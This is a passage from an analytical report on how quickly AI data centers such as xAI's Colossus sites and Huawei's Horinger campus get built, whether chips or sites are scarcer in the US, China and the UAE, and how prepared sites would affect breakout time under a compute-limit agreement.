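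The finding on size is weaker than it looks because large hyperscale campuses made up 94 percent of the sample. If that share counts projects, only about eight smaller ones were available for comparison. SynMax also excludes extreme delays from its medians. Because it sells the full forecasts to clients, its public summary gives the five-month improvement but not the resulting build time. The summary is evidence that builds got faster in 2025, but it doesn't provide a duration for any row of the table above.

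### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is the standard example of a fast build. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, converted a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, reports that the first cluster had about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and 130 MW of computing power and came online in 122 days.

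xAI did not have to build a shell because it used an existing factory, but the factory had not held an AI cluster, so xAI still had to supply cooling, power distribution and electricity. Mobile gas turbines provided power before the grid could provide enough. The site's second substation was still not fully connected in March 2025, six months after the 100,000 chips were in place, and the third was not complete until around the start of 2026.

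Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a partly independent timeline. Construction began on 24 April 2024 with a new road on the site, and Epoch estimates that the cluster reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September, 131 days later. This differs from xAI's figure by only nine days, which could be because the two count different events as the start. The start date is better supported than the September date, which xAI may well have supplied, since Epoch draws on company disclosures as well as satellite images.

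Most of the other well-known numbers come only from the companies:

- The figure of 19 days from the first rack's arrival to the start of training comes from NVIDIA, in an announcement promoting the networking equipment it sold to xAI. NVIDIA does not say how many chips were training on the nineteenth day.
- The comparison with a normal build comes from xAI's website, which BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes. xAI says that others told it the job would take 24 months.
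- SpaceX's similar benchmark, about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land, appears in its prospectus without a source. It does fall inside Power Magazine's range.

Press accounts have also exaggerated xAI's achievement. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes a 300 MW facility built in 122 days, but Epoch puts the site at 139 MW of IT power in September 2024 and 278 MW the following February, almost ten months after work began. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says that xAI built the cluster "from scratch", although SpaceX itself says that it reused a factory.

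xAI paid for the speed later. By September 2025 it had started taking out the air-cooled chillers from the original build and putting in cooling towers, and Epoch's estimate of the site's working capacity fell by about a quarter until November. The permit for the gas turbines dates from July 2025, ten months after the cluster reached 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI notes that xAI may have run turbines before it had permits. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since found that xAI ran turbines in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, and SpaceX warns its investors that courts or regulators could halt them.

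A government that has decided to break an agreement would care little about a late air permit, so the Colossus 1 timeline may be closer to what it could achieve than ordinary commercial timelines are. But xAI had priority as an NVIDIA customer and workers who could come and go freely, and a government working under sanctions or in secret might have neither.

### Colossus 2

xAI started its next Memphis site in early 2025 and set out to reach 1 GW within twelve months. It began with a building here too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the purchase of an existing warehouse of about a million square feet to 7 March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has land clearing beside the building from 28 February, a week earlier.

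| Milestone | Planned or claimed | Epoch's estimate of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster, about 110,000 chips | 91 days, from a start that SpaceX does not date | Running by 19 October 2025, 233 days after land clearing |
| Second cluster, another 110,000 chips | 64 days after the first | Running by 6 April 2026, but not yet on 13 January |
| 1 GW of facility power | February 2026, after 12 months | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026, after 13 to 15.5 months |
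| 1.5 GW of IT power | | Projected for February 2027 |

The third row is calculated from Epoch's figures for IT power, which are 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so the site drew roughly 0.6 GW in April and 1.2 GW in June.

SpaceX's 91 days cannot cover the whole build, because 91 days before 19 October is 20 July, when work had been under way for almost five months. They may run from the start of installation inside the building. The 64 days are also hard to match with Epoch's record, since 64 days after 19 October is 22 December and Epoch still saw only the first cluster three weeks later. Either SpaceX counted from a later date here too, or Epoch, which works partly from occasional images, missed the change.

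Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch's researchers found cooling for only about 350 MW in a satellite image, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have overstated the site's power by a factor of about three. The site reached 1 GW three to five months after the announcement, which is a modest delay for a large project, and it still reached its first 200 MW faster than the 15-month clusters did.

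Power was the limiting step in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 200 MW of cooling on site by 22 August, which is the basis for the "six months to 200 MW" that Bisnow and others repeated. Epoch found on 8 September that xAI had installed several gas turbines but had not fully connected them, and it dates the first running cluster to 19 October. For about eight weeks, the site had cooling for a cluster but apparently lacked the electricity to run it. The turbines are just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests xAI may have chosen that location to get faster approval.

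### What can replace a prepared site

Both Memphis sites combined an existing building with on-site generation, and neither was a data center beforehand. A party without a powered shell can still start well ahead of one with only bare land if it has some of the same components, such as a suitable building or a power supply.

**Converted factories and warehouses** take the place of a new shell, which saves about ten months. Colossus 1 took four months instead of the usual 15, which fits that estimate. A factory may also come with some grid power. OpenAI and its partners are converting a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that already has a substation, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site will reach no more than 0.3 GW. Colossus 1 also stopped growing at about that size, with 340 MW of IT power. Larger sites need new buildings, new power or both. Local politics can be a limit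 too, since Lordstown has banned future data centers.

An older data center can also serve this way. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional site in 2017, and Meta shifted its focus to AI in early 2025. Its power was due to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

**Cryptocurrency mines** run their computers around the clock, so their owners already have the power contract and substation that take a newcomer four years to get. In SynMax's sample, mining sites also went from land clearing to a first structure faster than any other type, though there were few of them. The buildings are less useful. Miners typically cool their machines with outside air and accept power interruptions, whereas AI racks need liquid cooling and a training run needs steady power. Converting a mine is therefore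 closer to a full fit-out than to swapping computers, and there appears to be no study of how long it takes. Conversion also doesn't add power, so a 50 MW mine can only become a 50 MW AI site.

**On-site generation** can save most of the four-year wait for the grid. In an early analysis, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, called it the most viable near-term way to power very large clusters, because permits for new transmission lines and grid connections for new power plants took up to ten years. It thought gas turbines could readily supply hundreds of megawatts at one site, and Colossus 2 has since passed 900 MW.

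Turbine supply limits how quickly a site can build its own gas plant. Quartz, citing IEEE Spectrum, reports waits of up to seven years for new gas turbines, and some data centers are buying refurbished jet engines instead. xAI avoided the queue partly by using equipment from firms such as Solaris Energy Infrastructure, according to CRE Daily, but this works only for the first few buyers, until the available equipment runs out. A gas site also needs a pipeline, which Oracle's New Mexico campus lacks, and if the plant feeds the grid, it may need step-up transformers, which take more than three years to arrive. Of these delays, a state with turbines already in storage would face only the pipeline.

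**Prefabricated modules** let crews assemble power and cooling units in a factory while others prepare the ground. Eusterman (2026), in *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*, says his company delivers AI-ready data centers in nine months, less than half the usual time. Giga sells these modules, and the claim has not been independently checked. Nine months is still plausible for a site that already has power, and would be about six months less than the 15-month clusters took.

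Meta went further and at first skipped the permanent building. In 2025 it put chips worth more than $100 million into large climate-controlled tents with prefabricated power and cooling, before the concrete walls beside them had cured. SynMax found that one of these sites went from land clearing to a first structure in eight weeks, the fastest project in its data. SynMax excluded the tents from its medians because of their specialised use and higher operating risk. Meta's portfolio as a whole took longer than the industry average, so the tents' speed reflects the construction method rather than Meta building faster in general.

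Tents and modules don't supply electricity, so a party that uses them still needs a grid reservation, a mine's grid connection or its own turbines. Judging by Memphis, the most effective combination is an ordinary industrial building with a gas supply, and every industrial country has many of those.

### Time remaining from each stage

The last table applies these figures to the five stages of site readiness, assuming a first cluster of 100 to 200 MW whose chips are ready to deliver. It measures the time saved relative to bare land without permits or power. The time saved has two columns because starting from bare land takes much less time with on-site generation than when waiting for the grid.

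| Starting point | Months left | Months saved, against on-site power | Months saved, against a new grid connection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land held | 18–36 with on-site power, 48 or more on the grid | 0 | 0 | Estimated |
| Permits and grid power secured | 15–24, or until the utility delivers if that is later | 3–12 | 24–33 or more | Estimated |
| Powered shell | 4–10 | 14–26 | 38–44 or more | 4 estimated from Colossus 1; 5 assumed by Epoch; 10 measured, as the wait for switchgear |
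| Fitted-out hall without chips | 1–2 | 17–34 | 46–47 or more | Claimed by NVIDIA (19 days) and SpaceX (64 days) |
| Running cluster | 0 | 18–36 | 48 or more | |

The first two rows use Power Magazine's range, SemiAnalysis's 15 months, SpaceX's two-year benchmark and Electrical Contractor's four years. Each saving is the difference between two fast builds or two slow builds.

For a party that depends on the grid, reserving power in advance saves at least two years, more than any other advance step. For a party with turbines, the same reservation saves at most a year, and building the shell in advance saves the most, at 11 to 14 months. Finishing the hall as well saves another 3 to 8 months, mainly because the switchgear and cooling are already on site. A party could get much of that last saving by storing the same equipment in a warehouse instead.

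The remaining time would be longer for a gigawatt. Colossus 2 started with a warehouse and still needed 13 to 15.5 months to reach that size, because each block of capacity had to wait for its own turbines and coolers. Anyone holding ten separate 100 MW shells could fit them out at the same time if they had ten crews and ten sets of equipment.

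## Are sites or chips the scarcer input?

A prepared site adds training capacity only if its owner has chips to put in it. In the United States, companies have recently had more trouble finding powered buildings than chips, although a memory shortage has narrowed the difference. In China, chips are scarcer, and builders appear to have more halls and electricity than they can use. The Gulf states can build quickly but must import their chips.

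### Chips without shells

In late 2025, the host of the Bg2 podcast asked Satya Nadella whether he agreed with NVIDIA's chief executive that there was no chance of a computing glut for two to three years. Nadella replied that Microsoft had chips but no warm shells to put them in, because it was struggling to finish buildings fast enough close to power. "It's not a supply issue of chips," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that for the past few years the company had been "short the space or the power" rather than processors, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

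Neither said how many chips were idle. Both were also answering worries about overbuilding, and a shortage of buildings is easier to admit to investors than a shortage of customers. But their statements fit the wider US evidence. Data-center vacancy is near 1 percent, and grid connections take four years.

Microsoft's account of its capacity shortage changed during 2026. In April it forecast that it would stay short of capacity at least through the end of the year, and it attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in 2026 capital spending to higher component prices. When an analyst asked whether the company could get past its physical component constraints, Hood said she was confident it could, and that much of the remaining work was getting processors and storage in place.

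By July, Microsoft (2026) had cut the time between a chip's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. That would have been hard if most new chips were still waiting for a data hall. However, the measure may start at the data center's loading dock and so miss chips held in a warehouse. Microsoft added about 1 GW of capacity that quarter, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply.

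On the same call, Hood described how Microsoft protects itself against overbuilding. Land and buildings are a small part of the total cost, and the company can change the timing of construction. Chips cost far more but have shorter lead times, so Microsoft buys them late. A company that follows this plan will often have sites ready before it has chips for them, which gives Microsoft an ordinary business reason to hold latent capacity.

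Microsoft's spending figures can't show whether sites or chips are scarcer. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up roughly two-thirds of its capital spending in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft (2026), and about three-quarters in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Higher component prices would raise that share even if Microsoft bought the same number of chips, and so would an accounting change in July that moved some data-center leases out of capital spending. Martin's *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026) reports that capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, although the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion. Late chip deliveries could explain the shortfall, but so could several other things.

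Memory chips are in short supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. NVIDIA is the largest buyer of HBM, and even it is reducing the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027 because of cost and limited supply, according to Epoch AI. But Microsoft has not said that it has finished halls sitting empty for lack of chips. Sites and chips are probably both in short supply in the United States now.

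A rough calculation also suggests that sites are the scarcer input. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The first 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 drew about 490 MW, or 2.2 kW each, and at that rate the 2026 chips would need about 13 GW of IT power. If three-quarters of them go to US sites, roughly the US share of the world's AI computing power in 2025, those sites would need nearly 10 GW for the computers, or 13 GW with cooling and losses. SynMax estimates that the United States added about 11 GW of data centers of every kind in 2025. Some new chips will replace old ones in existing halls, which reduces the need for new sites, but the calculation excludes other companies' chips, which would increase it.

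### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how much money is lost when a site opens late. It models a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries and calculates its lifetime value in each. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus a final sale value. It averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on gas turbines until it is connected.

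The US data center in the model is worth about $10 billion. Its value falls as follows when one condition changes:

| Change | Loss in value, $ million |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, of which buyers pay 60 percent | 172 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |

A full data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones over $2 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller because the revenue still arrives later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that "time to power" matters most when companies decide where to build. They mean the months from project approval, when a developer has its permits and a confirmed power source, to the first running chips.

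Their estimates are 22 months for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. These figures count only the time after permits and power are settled, so they are comparable with stage 2 of site readiness. The US figure is at the slow end of the 15 to 24 months estimated for that stage. The ranking is sensitive to small changes in timing, and an extra year's delay would drop the United States from second of the ten countries to fifth.

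The finding has limits. Revenue affects the data center's value more than any of the costs in the table, with a 5 percent rise in revenue adding about 8.5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because the industry keeps its costs private and they had to rely mostly on public data.

In the model, chips that arrive a year late postpone the same revenue as a site that opens a year late. The model also assumes that every country can buy chips at about the same price, which is reasonable for Texas or Finland. China, which cannot buy the best foreign chips freely, is not among the ten countries. The model therefore explains where companies build when they can get chips, but it can't show whether chips or sites are scarcer in a country where they can't.

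Netzer's figures help explain why companies prepare sites early. A 100 MW shell costs $400–800 million, and having one ready saves a developer with its own power about a year. That year is worth $543 million, about the price of the shell. A developer who expects to get chips can justify the building on commercial grounds alone, so a stock of shells in the United States is weak evidence that anyone is preparing to break an agreement.

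### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese case is a Huawei campus outside Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, up from 19,000 and 42 MW in June 2025, and projects 141,000 and 351 MW for early 2028.

Horinger is small by US standards. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100, based on speeds listed in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). If Colossus 2 uses Blackwell chips throughout, it had about a million H100-equivalents in June 2026, when its capacity was 946 MW. Horinger would then have about 8 percent of Colossus 2's computing speed but 18 percent of its power. Horinger has only now reached the size of the largest AI data center of August 2024, a Google site that Epoch AI estimates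 had 80,000 H100-equivalents.

The gap between the two percentages comes from the chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as Colossus 2. Its next building, Building 6, may use even more, since Epoch projects that it will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kilowatts each. A developer short of electricity would not use it this way, which suggests that power does not limit Huawei there.

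Construction has been slower than at the leading US sites. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Epoch finds that buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to running near full capacity, compared with about 15 months from groundbreaking for the comparable US clusters. The history of two buildings shows how uneven the last steps can be:

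- Building 1 was structurally complete by 24 February 2025 and running by 11 June, less than four months later.
- Building 4 was complete on the same date apart from several cooling towers, but Epoch did not count it as running until May 2026, almost 15 months later.

Building 4 was somewhere between a powered shell and a fitted-out hall during that time. The satellite images show that some cooling towers were missing at first and that a crane was still over the building in March 2026. They can't show whether Huawei was also waiting for chips, or whether it was in no hurry to finish the cooling because it had no chips to install.

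Epoch's estimates of the buildings' computing power already allow for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the Horinger New Area, the zone around the campus. If that rate applies to Huawei's halls, filling them would have brought the total in August to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. But the zone may include ordinary cloud data centers, and Huawei's AI halls could be much fuller or much emptier than the average. The occupancy rate also isn't comparable with the 1 percent vacancy rate in North America, which counts only unleased space.

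### Halls waiting for chips in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Each is much slower than NVIDIA's chips, so the total amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's 23 million.

Memory is the bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year divides by source of memory:

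| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left in the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips in the table are a model built to process prompts for finished AI systems, not for training. Huawei's software is another weakness. According to Epoch, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. A hall full of Huawei chips may therefore provide less training capacity than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

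Estimates of Huawei's chip production are uncertain. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 chips for that year, and Epoch now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Even another error of that size would leave Huawei far behind NVIDIA.

At Horinger's rate of power use, a year of Huawei's chip output would need about 2 GW of halls, which three sites in Inner Mongolia could together provide. Horinger should reach 351 MW. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger campus that may belong to ByteDance's AI operations, with 221 MW running now and 700 MW projected for the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is reportedly planning a third site of about 1 GW, also in Ulanqab, which could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, which The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia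 data centre* attributes to Bloomberg.

The planned chip orders look small next to the buildings. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, puts the order at at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. That is half of Epoch's estimate for 2026 production of the chip, but at the power use projected for Horinger's Building 6, the order would fill only about a third of the site.

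The VNET projection looks optimistic for the same reason. Epoch believes the site uses Ascend 910C chips, and reaching 700 MW with them would take roughly 350,000 more. Epoch's study of Huawei finds enough memory to make only about 430,000 in 2026 for all customers in China. Unless one buyer gets most of them, or newer chips take their place, VNET's new halls will be ready before the chips to fill them.

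The evidence that China has spare grid power is less direct. Tom's Hardware reports that some experts consider China far ahead of the United States in electricity supply, and VNET's plan for 10 GW of data centers assumes that power will be available. No published estimate seems to measure how long it takes to get power to a data center in China, as the Carnegie model does for other countries. The main evidence for spare capacity is that Chinese developers are willing to run inefficient chips at large scale and that racks around Horinger are partly empty.

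### The Gulf states

The UAE has the fastest sites in the Carnegie model, and a campus there can go from approval to first operation in 22 months. But the UAE makes no leading AI chips and depends on US export policy to get them, so a finished campus could still be waiting for shipments. Its latent capacity would be usable only with US consent or smuggled chips.

UAE sites are also less secure than they were. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and Iran's military threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in the UAE. In the Carnegie model, a UAE site is worth 1.7 percent less than a US one if the war is short and delays construction by six months. If the war is prolonged, the UAE site is worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE drops to sixth place.

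### How the same rule would weigh on each

Chips are arriving in the United States faster than buildings, and a hall has to be finished before the racks go in, so an agreement that barred its members from adding empty halls would soon slow the growth of running capacity there. It would have little effect in China at first, because builders there already have more space than chips to fill it. A limit on the total stock of empty halls would affect China more, because China might have to fill or give up buildings, while US owners have few finished halls standing idle.

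| Country | Scarcer input now | What an extra empty hall adds now | What would make empty halls matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Powered sites, by a narrowing margin | A running cluster within months | A limit on chips, or a worse memory shortage |
| China | Chips, because of memory | Little | Imports of foreign chips, or much more Chinese HBM |
| UAE | Chips, which it must import | Little without US approval | Looser US export policy |

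In the United States, the holdings that matter most today are therefore powered shells, fitted-out halls and the grid reservations behind them. In China they are stocks of chips and memory, because a hidden warehouse of HBM would add more training capacity there than another empty hall.

A change in export controls could quickly reverse this in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips, not counting pending orders for NVIDIA's H200. A million H200s, each about as fast as an H100, would exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output and need only about 1.3 GW of halls at Colossus 1's power use per chip. The three Inner Mongolia sites should have more unfilled capacity than that when they are complete. NVIDIA's chips also need about half the power of Huawei's, or less, for the same computing speed,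 although halls designed for Huawei's racks might need some rework.

Chinese chip production would take longer to change which input is scarcer. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of NVIDIA's output. Epoch roughly estimates 12 to 18 million for 2030, under optimistic assumptions about memory factories. Even if those later chips needed half as much power per H100-equivalent as the ones at Horinger, housing one year's output would take 13 to 19 GW. That is about as much as the United States could now make ready within a year, and by 2030 China could be short of sites as well.

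An agreement might also reverse the US position. If members complied and stopped buying AI chips while construction continued, the buildings now under way would be finished and then stand empty. At the 2025 pace, about 11 GW of new US data centers would open in the first year, though some would house ordinary computing. The United States would then have a surplus of halls, as China appears to have today.

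## How much could prepared sites shorten a breakout from a compute limit?

Prepared sites shorten a breakout most when a party has AI chips and nowhere to run them. Suppose a party breaks its limit with a single training run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips are in storage, the breakout takes 23 to 41 months from bare land with on-site power, 9 to 15 months from a powered shell, and 6 to 8 months from a fitted-out hall. If the chips are already running in declared halls, the breakout takes about five months whatever other sites the party owns. If the party needs two years to get chips, the breakout takes about 30 months, and a powered shell saves ten months at most unless the party depends on a new grid connection.

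No published estimate appears to isolate how much prepared sites would shorten a breakout. The nearest work may be the modelling of covert projects for Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to restrain AI development. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The figures here combine site durations with simple arithmetic about training runs.

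### The calculation

Breakout time has three parts:

breakout time = the longer of (time to obtain chips, time to ready a site) + installation and testing + training time

A party can look for chips and prepare a site at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts. Installation has to wait for both. Training time follows from the size of the run and the speed of the cluster:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

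Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data from one another and hardware fails. At an assumed 40 percent, an H100 rated at 990 trillion operations per second performs 396 trillion useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s then performs about 4×10^19 per second and completes a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about that much computing on a cluster of about that size.

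The same formula gives the training time for other runs and clusters. The megawatt figures assume 1 kilowatt of IT power per H100-equivalent.

| Training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 100,000 (100 MW) | 1 million (1 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 146 days | 15 days |
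| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days |

Utilization and numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, can change these times by a factor of three. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the coarser rounding can harm a model, so developers use 8-bit arithmetic only where training tolerates it. If an agreement counts every operation equally, an 8-bit run reaches the same FLOP total in about half the time.

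| Utilization | Days for 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 195 | 97 |
| 40% | 146 | 73 |
| 50% | 117 | 58 |

Scher and colleagues use the last of these combinations. Their runs would take two and a half times as long at 16 bits and 40 percent.

A developer could make up for a small cluster with a longer run, but only up to a point, because in a fast-moving field a developer that waits and then trains on better chips with a larger budget overtakes one that started early. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that the longest sensible run is about 4.5 months at current growth rates. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 146 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to that limit, so this is about the smallest cluster on which a developer would choose to do such a run today.

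### Three places the chips could be

The next table gives the length of the whole breakout, in months, for that run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Readying a first cluster of 100 to 200 MW takes from 1 to 2 months in a fitted-out hall to 18 to 36 months on bare land with on-site power. These times include an assumed one to two months for installation and testing.

| Starting point | Chips running in declared halls | Chips in storage, or diverted from declared halls | No spare chips, two years to get them |
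|---|---|---|---|
| Bare land, new grid connection | 5 | 53 or more | 53 or more |
| Bare land, on-site power | 5 | 23–41 | 30–41 |
| Permits and grid power secured | 5 | 20–29 | 30–31 |
| Powered shell | 5 | 9–15 | 30–31 |
| Fitted-out hall | 5 | 6–8 | 30–31 |

If a party's chips are already running in declared halls, it can switch them from permitted work to the prohibited run, so the only delay is the training time. With a million chips, the run takes 15 days. Filling an empty hall with chips takes longer than that, so spare buildings cannot speed up this breakout. They would help only if the party wanted to move its chips beyond the reach of inspectors.

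Under the Plan A scenario, the two governments would move existing chips to licensed data centers open to each other's auditors. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could track down 98.5 percent of those chips. The auditors should notice a prohibited run soon after it began, but their government might have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own draft treaty, which lets existing chips keep operating, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

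Prepared sites shorten a breakout most when the chips are in storage or diverted from a declared hall, because nearly every month the sites save comes off the breakout. Diverting chips also requires removing and moving the racks, for which the table includes up to a month. This affects only the fitted-out hall, because every other site takes longer than a month to prepare.

Many chips could be available for this. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They judge that much of the remainder is also traceable and that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners have never published anything about them. If the Plan A search missed 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would be missing. If each was as fast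 as an H100, they could finish the 5×10^26 run in seven weeks, but the party would need data halls with about 300 MW of capacity to house them.

More chips shorten training but take longer to install. xAI added about 3,400 H100-equivalents a day to its Colossus 1 cluster. At that pace, a crew with a fitted-out hall would install 100,000 chips in 29 days and finish the 146-day run on day 175. Installing a million would take 294 days, followed by a 15-day run. The fastest option is about 220,000 chips, which take 66 days to install and another 66 to finish the run. For this run, a party with one such crew would therefore gain nothing from having more than about 220 MW of hall. Ten crews at ten sites could install about 700,000 chips and finish the run in 41 days, so large stocks of finished halls shorten a single run only if the party has enough workers to fill them in parallel.

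**If there are no spare chips**, the party can build while it waits for new ones. The table uses two years for this wait, the time that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives for a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory. A party with permits and power can finish its building in that time, so already owning a shell saves it nothing. Even a party that would otherwise start from bare land with on-site power saves zero to ten months by owning a shell. A party that needs a new grid connection would wait longer for the connection than for the chips, so a grid reservation saves it almost two years.

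The wait for chips could be longer or shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Any site would be ready by then. A country whose chip factories are still running is closer to the storage case. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, a rate that could supply 100,000 in about six weeks if one project received all of them.

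*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, argues that an AI pause should keep every party at least two to three years from dangerous capabilities. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. The essay's margin is long to allow for errors, since an estimate of three years might turn out to be one. Every combination in the table with no spare chips meets that two-year minimum. With chips in storage, a party that has secured only its permits and power would need about two years, and one with a powered shell would need far less.

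The essay proposes lengthening breakout time by limiting chips and destroying the weights (the learned parameters) of some existing models. It does not consider sites. According to the table, limits on sites alone could meet the essay's standard only for chips outside declared halls, and only if nobody held finished shells.

### When a 10 MW hall is enough

A low training limit makes large shells matter less. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10,000 H100-equivalents in a 10 MW hall could exceed the limit in three days. A thousand, drawing 1 MW, would need 29 days, and a hundred in a shipping container would need 292. Space of that size is easy to find even in a tight market, since the 148 MW of vacant capacity in CBRE's eight North American markets is equivalent to fourteen 10 MW halls. A developer's empty 500 MW campus would therefore add almost nothing to a party's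 ability to exceed this limit.

A shell's size still affects how serious the violation could be. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. The 10 MW hall could repeat that run in 12 days, using four times the limit, but the result would be roughly a model that anyone could download in 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's is more than a hundred times larger and would occupy the same hall for four years. If the other members mainly fear a new frontier model, large shells keep much of their importance however low the limit is.

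That importance shrinks if algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two more years of that trend, a party could match a 5×10^26 FLOP model with about 5.6×10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish in 162 days. The 10 MW hall could then do roughly what a 100 MW hall does now. The draft treaty bans research into better algorithms partly because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

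An agreement could also make long runs on small clusters worthwhile. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* derives its 4.5-month limit on a sensible run from annual growth of 1.37 times in computing per dollar, 3 times in algorithmic efficiency and 3.5 times in spending. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 14 times a year, and the longest sensible run, in years, is one divided by the natural logarithm of that number. If an agreement froze spending and algorithms while chips kept improving, the same formula would give just over three years. In that time, the 10 MW hall could complete about 4×10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as was used to train Grok 4. But the other members would have those three years to find the hall.

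### Splitting a run across sites

In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every small step. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers put all the chips on one campus. In distributed training, each site runs many steps alone and then exchanges a condensed update with the others, which needs far less bandwidth. Training loses some efficiency because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

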